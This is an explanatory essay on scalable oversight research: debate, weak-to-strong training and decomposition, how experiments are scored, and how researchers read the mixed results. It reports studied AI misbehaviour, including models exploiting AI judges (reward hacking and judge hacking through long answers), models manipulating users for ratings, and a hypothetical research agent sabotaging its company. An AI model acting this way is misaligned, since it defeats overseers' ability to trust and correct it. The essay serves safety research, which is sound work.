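# What mixed and negative results imply for scalable oversight

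## What scalable oversight is and how its experiments are scored

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Supervision here means any signal that steers or checks a model, such as labels on examples, rewards during training or written criticism of an answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2018, and the best known include debate, weak-to-strong training and decomposition. Proponents of the wider research programme ("the agenda") believe that some such methods will work and will help align very capable AI, which means making it act as people intend.

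### The limits of feedback

Developers shape a language model largely through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted scores. In a variant called RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the reward. Both methods teach the model to produce what the judge approves of, and a judge who cannot tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one will approve of both. Long training makes this worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model comes to exploit its AI judge's systematic errors, a form of reward hacking, and notes that the problem grows when the judge is weaker than the model.

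How well a person can supervise a model depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture, and moves on to tasks a person can only judge, such as a robot's backflip. It then considers tasks where a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. The effect of a policy on economic growth takes years to observe, and a quick substitute such as user satisfaction gives the model an incentive to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) adds the case of a model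 that writes a million lines of intricate code, which no human reviewer could reliably call safe to run.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes between using an oversight method to train a model so that honesty is its best policy and using it to catch false and harmful output from a model already in use. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but many later experiments tested it only as an aid to a judge.

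### Debate, weak-to-strong training and decomposition

Irving and colleagues explain debate using the question of where to go on holiday. The person asking, who acts as the judge, can compare two destinations given the relevant facts but cannot research every place on earth. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, each name a destination. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge then names a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to open with an answer that the opponent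 cannot successfully challenge, and after training the developers can use the opening answer without running the debate. In a common variant, one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, assesses or attacks it.

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge program limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, if it is given a single worked answer. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed to be far larger, if it is given a debate between perfect players. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to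 that half. They repeat the step until one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Each round halves the range, so a billion candidates take about thirty rounds. The theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who never errs on the final check. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and treat whether people judge well enough as a question for experiment.

Weak-to-strong training gives the supervisor no help and relies on the strong model to perform better than the labels it learns from. For example, a friend who has hardly travelled might go through thousands of pairs of destinations, marking which would suit a given traveller and often getting it wrong. A strong model that has read far more about the places then trains on those labels. It may copy the friend's mistakes, or it may learn what the friend was trying to express and rank the destinations better than the friend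 could. The second outcome is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues think it is possible because a pretrained model may already represent the relevant concept, so the supervisor only needs to elicit it. They train a small model on true labels, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on true labels. They contrast this approach with scalable oversight in the narrower sense of helping the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the wider sense and counts weak-to-strong supervision as a way to study the same problem.

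With decomposition, the traveller splits the question into parts, such as which places they can reach before their leave ends, what each would cost, and what the weather is like in February. Copies of a model answer the parts, and the traveller weighs the answers and chooses. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes the idea as breaking a task into "many small and mostly independent tasks", which lets people supervise the steps of the reasoning as well as its result. Christiano and colleagues turn it into a training method, iterated amplification. A human H works with several copies of the model X, and the team, written Amplify^H(X), answers a question that neither could answer as well alone. X then learns to predict the team's answers. This improves X, so the next team is a little better, and X trains on that team's answers too. At the start X answers at random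 and H does all the work; later H mostly coordinates. The key assumption is that the team does better than a single copy of X. It need only do somewhat better for X to have something to learn, but this still requires a person who can find useful subquestions. Irving and colleagues use the holiday example to compare decomposition with debate. If the traveller can rank any two destinations, a debate needs only two turns, since Bob will find the better place if there is one. Decomposition needs something like a knockout tournament, about ten rounds deep for a thousand destinations.

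### Why every experiment needs a proxy

Scoring these methods requires correct answers, but the methods are meant for questions that people cannot answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a basic obstacle because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on tasks that need scalable oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues identified another obstacle, which was that no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Stronger models reduce the second obstacle but make trustworthy answers harder to obtain.

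Experimenters therefore use a present-day proxy for humans overseeing superhuman AI. A less capable person or model acts as the overseer, and its judgments are scored against a known answer key.

Experiments often use a weaker model in place of the human overseer. Burns and colleagues had small models supervise large ones, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge arguments by Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. In this setup, the overseer and the model it oversees differ in capability. Model judges are appealing largely because they are cheap and fast, but their mistakes may not resemble a person's.

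Other experiments create an information gap by hiding something from the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, when few systems could outthink a person, and described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their small demonstration, two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels and 88.9% of the time from a debate in which the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to text. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of around 7,000 tokens (word fragments), while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had matched against the story. Kenton and colleagues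 (2024) object that hiding information limits the judge artificially, since superhuman AI would presumably also surpass people in reasoning and mathematics.

A third choice is a human non-expert. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors would then grade the result. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used labels from existing datasets in place of experts and let participants question the model but not retrain it.

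Christiano and colleagues tested decomposition with the most artificial stand-in for a human, a hand-written algorithm for splitting each of five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Their model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. This result is evidence about the training loop, but they say explicitly that it isn't evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

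A fair test uses the answer key only for scoring and keeps it away from the method under study, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics problems in 2026. Some leakage is hard to avoid. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked results against true labels many times while improving their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. Because experiments need an answer key, they are mostly limited to verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked mechanically, but oversight is needed most on fuzzy tasks such as open-ended research, where quality is a matter of judgment.

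### Judge accuracy, model accuracy and the performance gap recovered

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer in the key after following the protocol. It means little without a comparison, the simplest being the judge working alone. In Khan and colleagues' test, model judges scored 48% and human judges 60% when they saw neither a debate nor the story the questions were about, while a model judge with the whole story scored 92.5%. Another comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. Experimenters usually assign that model the wrong answer half the time, but in open consultancy it chooses which answer to argue for.

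Sudhir and colleagues show how judge accuracy can mislead. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side of grade-school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would beat most careful protocols without any oversight. Assigned consultancy, by contrast, is too easy a baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model defends it, and the false answer 0.6 when the model defends that, the advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A protocol with a negative score would reward lying, even if the judge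 were accurate with today's mostly truthful models.

The final measure of a training method is the accuracy of the trained model, meaning how often its own answers match the key after it has learned from the judge's verdicts. Many experiments don't measure this because they are inference-only, which means that the experimenters prompt existing models to follow a protocol and never train them on the outcome. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2024 tests as a proxy for the value of debate as a training signal, and point out that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters whose training has converged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer by testing whether debate helps a weak judge produce better reward labels. Higher judge accuracy should improve training, but it may not once a model starts to optimise against the judge. When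 Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic in 2026, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The third measure allows comparison across tasks of different difficulty. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a method closes:

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same strong model trained on true labels scores 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the model trained on weak labels only matched its supervisor, negative if it did worse, and 1 if it matched the model trained on true labels. By this measure, Burns and colleagues recovered from about a tenth to nearly four fifths of the gap, depending on the task and the method. PGR does not measure absolute accuracy, however,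 and the model trained on weak labels in the example still gets three questions in ten wrong.

Researchers also choose different floors. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Kenton and colleagues in 2026 used the best accuracy their model reached when it trained against the judge without a critic, 72.63%. The peak was 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with training on the true answers, which gives debate a PGR of 0.45. The judge scored 66.70% when it solved the problems itself. Using that score as the floor, following Burns and colleagues' definition, would give debate a PGR of 0.76 and training without a critic a PGR of 0.56. Both floors are valid, but the higher one isolates what the critic adds, while the lower one shows how far the trained model has moved beyond its supervisor. With the higher floor, the whole gap is under five percentage points, so a one-point change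 in accuracy shifts the PGR by about 0.21.

The ceiling is also a choice, because it is the score of one particular reference model. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of models that learn human preferences from weak labels, the best method scored on average 0.11 points higher than the model trained on true labels from the same source. A method can therefore have a PGR slightly over 1.

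### Three claims that a result might support

Suppose a debate experiment produces the invented numbers above. The narrowest conclusion is that this set of rules, with this judge and these questions, raised accuracy from 60% to 70%. This is a protocol claim, and repeating the experiment with new questions can confirm or overturn it fairly quickly.

A family claim is that some protocol of the same general kind can work, perhaps with other rules, better-trained judges or stronger debaters. In sandwiching, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, researchers revise a strategy over many attempts and end by judging such a claim, namely whether any strategy of that type suffices. A single null result is weak evidence against a family claim, because the experimenters may have picked a poor variant. Failures are stronger evidence when they recur across variants or have a cause that no variant could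 escape. Bowman's slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* raise one possible cause of this kind, that the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge. A success directly supports the family claim, but only for overseers and questions that resemble those in the test.

The agenda claim, that such methods can help align very capable AI, depends on premises that accuracy scores cannot establish. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out some of them for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent must have become good at debate; being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest; it must stay about as honest once deployed; and its work must tolerate occasional errors. Tests of judge accuracy mainly examine the link between debating well and honesty, and provide almost no evidence about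 behavior after deployment. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael doubts that even solving debate would solve alignment, because an overseer sees what a user asked for, which may differ from what the user wanted, and users can be mistaken about what they want. Failure of one method would not automatically refute the agenda claim either. If every form of debate misled human judges, weak-to-strong training would remain an option because it does not require the supervisor to follow an argument.

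## Three readings of the mixed results

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes an experiment by Bowman's group at New York University. It tested whether people could answer hard multiple-choice questions about a text of about 5,000 words without taking the roughly twenty minutes needed to read it. Skilled writers argued for and against the possible answers and pointed to key quotations. Other people then chose an answer under a time limit. They did no better with the arguments than without them, though the quotations helped a little. Adding counterarguments in a follow-up experiment did not help either.

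The discussion under the post contains three different reactions. Beth Barnes, who had run similar debates about a short story, did not expect debate to work reliably on such questions, because human debaters often cannot explain why a passage seems to imply something. Paul Christiano suspected that longer debates would succeed where a single round had failed. Bowman called the result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice, and advised most readers not to change their minds.

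People interpret the mixed results on scalable oversight in three ways. The pessimistic reading is that the failures and small gains are evidence against the agenda itself. The proxy reading is that they are evidence only against the stand-ins researchers have used to test it. The agnostic reading is that the experiments are too small or too narrow to be strong evidence either way. People often combine these readings, treating one failure as informative and another as a product of the experiment's design. Most of the published argument is about debate as an oversight method.

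### The pessimistic reading: evidence against the agenda

Pessimists argue that the experiments were set up in ways that favoured the overseer. The questions had known answers. In many of the reading tests, debaters could back a claim with verified quotations, so a liar could not invent evidence. The debaters were students or ordinary commercial models, with no known plan to deceive anyone outside the game, and their advantage over the judge was often access to a story that takes half an hour to read. People overseeing superhuman AI could not count on any of these conditions. The gains have also been modest. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate in 2026, its peak accuracy was about two points higher than without a critic, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a four-point rise in judge accuracy. Because these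 gains came in favourable conditions, pessimists expect smaller ones when oversight is harder.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a small gap between debater and judge also leaves little room for improvement. Julian Michael, who led a 2023 study of human debates, expects the benefits of debate to grow with the gap in expertise. If he is right, debate could help only a little with questions about a short story and still help a lot where the gap is wider. The pessimist expects a wider gap mainly to give a dishonest debater more ways to mislead. Neither expectation follows from the experiments that produced the small gains.

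The pessimistic case is stronger where a failure has an explanation that would still apply in a better experiment. Barnes gave one in the discussion of Bowman's result. Suppose the question is whether a story hints that a character is lying. A careful reader may be right about this because of the style and choice of words, without knowing which words gave that impression. That reader cannot give the real reason in a debate, however many rounds it has. A related difficulty is that when the evidence lies in ten quotations that each prove little, the honest debater has to estimate how much each one contributes and whether they add up or merely repeat each other. Barnes did not think this explained Bowman's failure, which looked more like a result of the debates being too short. John Wentworth has made a comparable case against decomposition, arguing that people are poor at splitting hard problems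 into separate parts.

Other explanations concern the judge. In two of the five model pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge checked the answer less often after hearing a critic, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarize. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic without a word limit soon won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. They think judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a post by Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, warns more generally that models may become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

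Still, these are several separate causes. A word limit dealt with the long-winded critic, though it also made explanations shorter, and the judges in the other three pairings kept checking. A cause that no variant could avoid would have to resemble the one Barnes described, where the debater cannot state the reasons for a true belief. No one knows how many of the questions that matter for oversight are of that kind.

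Pessimists also object to how researchers have explained their failures. When one round of argument did not help, researchers proposed several rounds. When two rounds did not help, Bowman's group remained "broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task". When model debaters performed badly, researchers said the models were too weak to argue well. When debate did little for judges who could already see the evidence, researchers pointed out that they had not trained the debaters. Each explanation may be correct, but researchers who find a new one after every failure could continue indefinitely without discovering that they were mistaken.

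In at least two cases, researchers later tested the explanation. Michael and colleagues ran longer debates in 2023, and judges did better with them than with consultancy. Those debates also hid the full text of the story from the judge, so the extra rounds may not explain all of the improvement. Kenton's group said in 2024 that it meant to study training next, and its 2026 experiment found a benefit that prompting alone could not have shown. An excuse that leads to a prediction, and then to an experiment that could have contradicted it, is a normal part of research. The complaint is stronger against untested explanations, such as the claim that human judges would succeed where model judges fail on the hardest tasks.

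Responding to Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, raised a broader objection. The commenter expected debate research to produce something that seems to work before something that does, which would encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Rohin Shah, one of the study's authors, replied that the same reasoning would also be an argument against most safety work in most other fields. Shah also usually has in mind AI that makes human workers obsolete, rather than superintelligence. The commenter wanted researchers to work out when debate fails catastrophically and saw little use in higher benchmark scores. The mixed results did not cause this pessimism about the agenda, and a run of good results would not have removed it.

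### The proxy reading: evidence against the stand-ins

The theory of debate concerns trained players, but most experiments have been inference-only. A model that is only prompted to debate has no incentive to find the winning argument, and its opponent has had no practice at exposing a weak one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) applies a similar criticism to the theory. Theoretical work has mainly studied which answers a judge could certify with the help of a debate. But people cannot compute the answers they want from the model, so they also need a training process that teaches the model to produce them. The paper concludes that learning should be central to any study of scalable oversight. Neither theorems about perfect players nor inference-only experiments show whether training can teach a model to produce those answers.

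Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that the difference matters. They describe the benefits found in earlier work as limited to toy settings, tasks with an information gap, or inference-only tests. In their own experiment, the main benefit appeared during training, when the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. Someone who compared the two protocols only before training would have missed this, because the model had not yet learned any deception for the critic to prevent.

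Weak debaters are another possible reason for null results. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael sums up the evidence by saying that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating". Michael expects debate to become competitive only after the kind of investment in human feedback that companies have made in RLHF. The 2023 study gives some support to this view. Its human debaters were far better than GPT-4, and honest debaters' own mistakes, which more skill should prevent, accounted for 46% of the judges' errors in human debates.

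For a time, there may have been no suitable pair of models for testing debate. A commenter on Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper argued that only the most powerful models of the day could judge a debate constructively. GPT-3.5 was too weak, the commenter said, and GPT-4 was so close to the debaters in ability that any benefit would be hard to measure. A member of Khan's team agreed that judges weaker than GPT-4 had not worked. The results two years later in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* fit this account. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in the three most capable of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two. However, two of those three pairings were tested on a harder set of puzzles, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of model ability from that of task difficulty.

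Many experiments also force a model to defend an assigned answer. Optimists sometimes discount null results for this reason, since a model may argue badly for something it would not otherwise assert. But the rule also weakens the consultancy baseline, as Sudhir and colleagues pointed out, so it can make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* made the comparison fairer to consultancy by letting the proposer choose an answer and the critic choose whether to agree, and debate still won in three pairings. Those three successes are therefore more convincing, and the two failures cannot be attributed to assigned answers.

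The judge may be the least faithful stand-in. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models as judges of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Neither kind of judge had to rely on a hidden text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most model judges did not improve nearly as much and some did worse. A researcher who used only models would have concluded that debate fails on these questions. The human result is also modest, since the judges chose between two statements and would have been right half the time by guessing. Their accuracy started below that level because the experimenters had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief.

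If people will judge the debates in practice, a failure with model judges may be misleading. But Kenton and colleagues think it realistic that developers will use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case the model judge isn't standing in for a person, so its failures are failures of the method. The proxy reading is therefore a more persuasive defense of debate as a way of helping people than of debate as a fully automated source of rewards.

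### The agnostic reading: weak evidence either way

Researchers have often read their own null results this way. Bowman thought the 2022 experiment should matter only to someone interested in "this exact constrained/trivial application" of debate. Khan's team first tried debates in which the judge and debaters had the same information, and failed to improve on the judge working alone. A member of the team later said these failures were not very strong evidence, because the group had tried for only a few weeks before moving to stories hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a condition that separates its successes from its null results, but presents it as a hypothesis because it is derived from only five pairings.

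The same doubts apply to the successes. The commenter on Khan and colleagues' paper thought readers should understand it as having found a case where debate works well, rather than as having chosen an interesting task in advance and found that debate works on it. If a team tries several tasks and studies the one that looks promising, a good result supports a protocol claim much more than a family claim. Khan's team reported its earlier attempts in an appendix, so readers can take this selection into account. Bowman's group likewise announced that after its two failures it would search more broadly and abandon unpromising settings quickly. This is a sensible way to find a usable task, but any success it produces needs a second test on a task chosen beforehand.

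Small samples add to the uncertainty. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, with human accuracy rising from 50.6% to 58.4%. But they give a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, which is no statistical evidence that it was real. Samples are small partly because human debates take so much time. Michael estimated that each one took about two person-hours, not counting training and supervising the participants.

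Yet a collection of weak studies can be informative if they agree. Several groups have found that debate helps when the debaters can read something hidden from the judge, and that the benefit shrinks or becomes inconsistent when the judge can see everything. That pattern is harder to attribute to chance than any single result, but it is difficult to quantify because the studies used different rules, tasks and judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does not fully reconcile its findings with earlier ones for the same reason. An agnostic can accept the pattern and still doubt that it reveals much about overseers and models unlike those tested.

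### Was the 2023 debate study a negative result?

The reception of Michael's 2023 study illustrates the longest-running of these disagreements. Experienced debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a story and argued about it before a judge who had not read it. The judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, and the paper called debate a promising approach. When habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* shared the abstract, a commenter called the study a "de-facto negative result".

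The commenter suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to present any outcome as encouraging. The statistical evidence also looked weak. The study tested debate and consultancy, each with human and AI debaters, and the only reported significant difference was between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). Testing several comparisons raises the chance that one will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck, and the commenter doubted that the result would survive an adjustment for this. The commenter was not optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger effect.

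Michael replied, "I genuinely see it as a positive result." The comparison between human debate and human consultancy was the study's main test, and the researchers expected a difference there before they began. They did not correct for multiple tests. Michael also thought consultancy was a reasonably strong baseline, since a persistent judge could keep questioning the consultant, though each extra turn carried a penalty. habryka had been puzzled that dishonest consultants succeeded only 40% of the time, since refusing to answer should leave the judge guessing and so succeed half the time. But the judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, so a consultant who refused to give evidence for it would look dishonest at once.

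Another author argued that careful judging would remove many of the remaining errors. That author and Michael had together judged 36 of the human debates without a mistake. Judges with the average accuracy of 84% would get 36 verdicts in a row right only about once in five hundred attempts, so the two were probably better judges than most. But they had also helped design the study, and Michael identified them as its top two scorers after the results were in. Their record is better evidence of what an expert judge might achieve with a short story than of how ordinary overseers would perform.

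A third participant pointed out that some of the same researchers had already published two papers whose titles said that debate does not help people answer hard reading questions. This is a good answer to the accusation of spin. Michael's reply also answers much of the objection about multiple tests, provided the main comparison really was fixed in advance, but p = 0.04 is still not strong evidence. Michael compared the ten-point advantage with the group's earlier failures, and it was an improvement on those. To the commenter, it seemed small compared with the effect one might expect if debate were a powerful method. Even so, the commenter reported "not updating very much", partly because they suspected that experiments often fail to measure what their designers intend.

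### Mowshowitz and the value of trusting the stronger model

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study attracted a different criticism. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the answers. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge could not see the source text and gave mixed results otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked what this taught anyone about scalable oversight, since the set-up seemed to avoid the actual problem.

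Mowshowitz objected that the stronger model in the study, Gemini Pro 1.5, was not trying to deceive anyone. A weaker judge such as Google's Gemma would therefore usually score best by accepting Gemini's answer, as in Sudhir and colleagues' OpenTrust. Mowshowitz concluded that it is extremely difficult to make a judge do better than trusting the stronger model, and that this trust fails catastrophically "when you need the judge the most". Mowshowitz also complained that the paper ignored how much computation debate requires, citing an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude of about eight to ten times as much as asking the question directly.

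One of the study's authors replied that the cost comparison was based on the wrong use of debate. The researchers were mainly interested in debate as a training method, which requires no debates after training. They had tested prompted models because that was cheaper and helped them choose tasks and baselines before paying for training. On trust, the author said that debate should in theory let a judge do better than by simply deferring to the stronger model, even when that model is honest. The author called the conclusion that this is extraordinarily difficult "probably too strong", given mixed results from an inference-only experiment.

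The answer about cost is convincing, and its emphasis on training also weakens the argument from trust. A judge who accepts everything gives every answer the same reward, and a model cannot learn from rewards that never vary. Blind trust is therefore useless as a training signal, even though it may be the best strategy for scoring well on a test with honest models. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment provided a useful signal, since the trained model became more accurate than the judge was when it solved the problems itself.

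This reply does not resolve Mowshowitz's main concern, because an experiment with honest models cannot establish that a judge would notice a dishonest one. In 2026 Kenton's group tried instructing its models to give wrong answers or mislead the judge, but training largely overrode the instructions. The group calls this a relatively mild test and leaves tests of models that have learned to misbehave for future work. On this point the exchange favours the agnostic reading over the other two, because the 2024 results are poor evidence either way about whether debate works against deception.

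### Tests that inform by succeeding and tests that inform by failing

Some of the disagreement comes from treating all failures alike. In a forum discussion of decomposition, one participant asked whether the method could still work if nobody ever managed to demonstrate it in an ambitious experiment, such as having a group of people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook when each has little time and none has read the book. The reply was that it could. Ought had historically chosen experiments whose success would support a case that AI could be made safe this way, and not experiments whose failure would show that decomposition cannot work.

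Success on the textbook exercise would be informative because hardly any unsound method would pass. A sound method might easily fail too, for lack of people, time or good software for dividing up the work, so a failure reveals little. The participant who gave the reply did not expect a small group to succeed without additional tricks, and thought Ought had not expected it either. Ought had discussed using larger groups, splitting questions automatically, and reusing earlier answers.

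Invented numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose a sound method passes a hard test 20 times in 100 and an unsound method passes it once. A pass is twenty times as likely from the sound method, but a failure is only about 1.2 times as likely from the unsound one. Suppose also that a sound method passes an easy test 95 times in 100 and an unsound one passes it 50 times. A failure is ten times as likely from the unsound method, but a pass is less than twice as likely from the sound one.

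Arcadia Alignment deliberately chose an easy test. Its researchers reason that if debate training does not improve accuracy on verifiable tasks, it almost certainly will not do so on fuzzy ones. To avoid the cost of training, they imitate it by generating several responses and keeping the one that does best in the debate. They regard success with this substitute as necessary but not sufficient. According to Kenton and colleagues, the outcome was mixed because adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

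Bowman's 2022 experiment falls between the two types. The group ruled out incompetent AI debaters as an explanation by paying skilled people to write the arguments, which made a failure more informative. But a sound form of debate could also have failed under the short format and strict time limit, so Bowman's cautious conclusion was reasonable.

People can easily decide after a failure that the test was too hard, so statements made beforehand deserve more weight. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if debates with many turns could not handle Bowman's questions, this would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning. Michael's 2023 result was consistent with Christiano's expectation, although the hidden story made the test somewhat different. The member of Khan's team who discounted the early failures also proposed a test in which GPT-5 debaters and a GPT-4 judge have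 the same information, on tasks where GPT-5 is much better. The researcher would become more pessimistic about debate if the debates did not improve on the judge's unaided score.

Carro and colleagues came fairly close to this in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and a range of weaker models as judges. Debate helped GPT-5.2 as a judge and appeared to harm Claude Sonnet 4. Both judges were already right about 85% of the time, which left little of the gap that the proposed test requires. The condition therefore remains largely untested.

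*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a way to make such commitments routine. Before running any debates, researchers can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If both conditions hold and debate still does not help, the null result should count against the method. A null result is predictable if either condition fails. Researchers would then be predicting failures that they now often excuse afterward, though the prediction needs to be tested on new pairings of critic and judge, since the five existing ones suggested it.

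### The factual questions that divide the readings

The three readings lead to different expectations about matters that experiments can address:

- How much of a strong model's ability can weak supervision recover, and does the strong model learn what its supervisor meant or copy the supervisor's errors? A pessimist expects the recovery to depend on convenient tasks, while an optimist expects better methods to extend it.
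- Does debate help a judge who can already see all the evidence? If it helps only by revealing hidden text, many of the successes concern finding information and not evaluating it.
- What happens to honesty when training rewards debaters for winning? The proxy reading predicts that good arguments will improve faster than tricks. The pessimistic reading predicts that judge hacking will return whenever developers relax the restrictions.
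- Can people split hard questions into parts that they can check, or do the important reasons resist being stated separately, as in Barnes's example?
- Do human overseers examine a model's arguments, or do they come to defer to it? The answer also determines how far results from model judges apply to people.
- Do the benefits grow or shrink as the gap between overseer and model widens? Michael expects growth, and much of the pessimistic case depends on the reverse.
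- Do results on mathematics, code and reading questions carry over to fuzzy tasks, and to models that are actively trying to deceive? The agnostic reading is strongest here, because few of the experiments have tested either.

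## How much weak supervision recovers from a stronger model

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family in their 2023 experiment. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest, so the researchers could test supervisors far less capable than their students. They turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, and a reward modelling task, where it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. The preference data came from the training of ChatGPT.

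For the language tasks, the small model trained on half of each dataset with true labels, then labelled the other half for the large model, the student. Its labels gave a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. The ceiling for the PGR was the performance of a copy of the large model trained on true labels.

Almost every student did better than its supervisor. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. In chess, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but they recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered less. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and hardly ever more than a fifth, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. This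 is the most worrying result because RLHF relies on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models.

The researchers suspected that a model trained only to predict text has no ready-made idea of which chatbot answers people prefer. To test this, they first trained the student on ChatGPT conversations without the ratings. The PGR on reward modelling rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. They also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Bootstrapping helped on chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, and no method worked in all three settings.

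### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student to agree with its supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so that it also reinforces the student's own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the probability the student gives to "yes", and w is the probability the supervisor gives to it. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The target h is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 or 0. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

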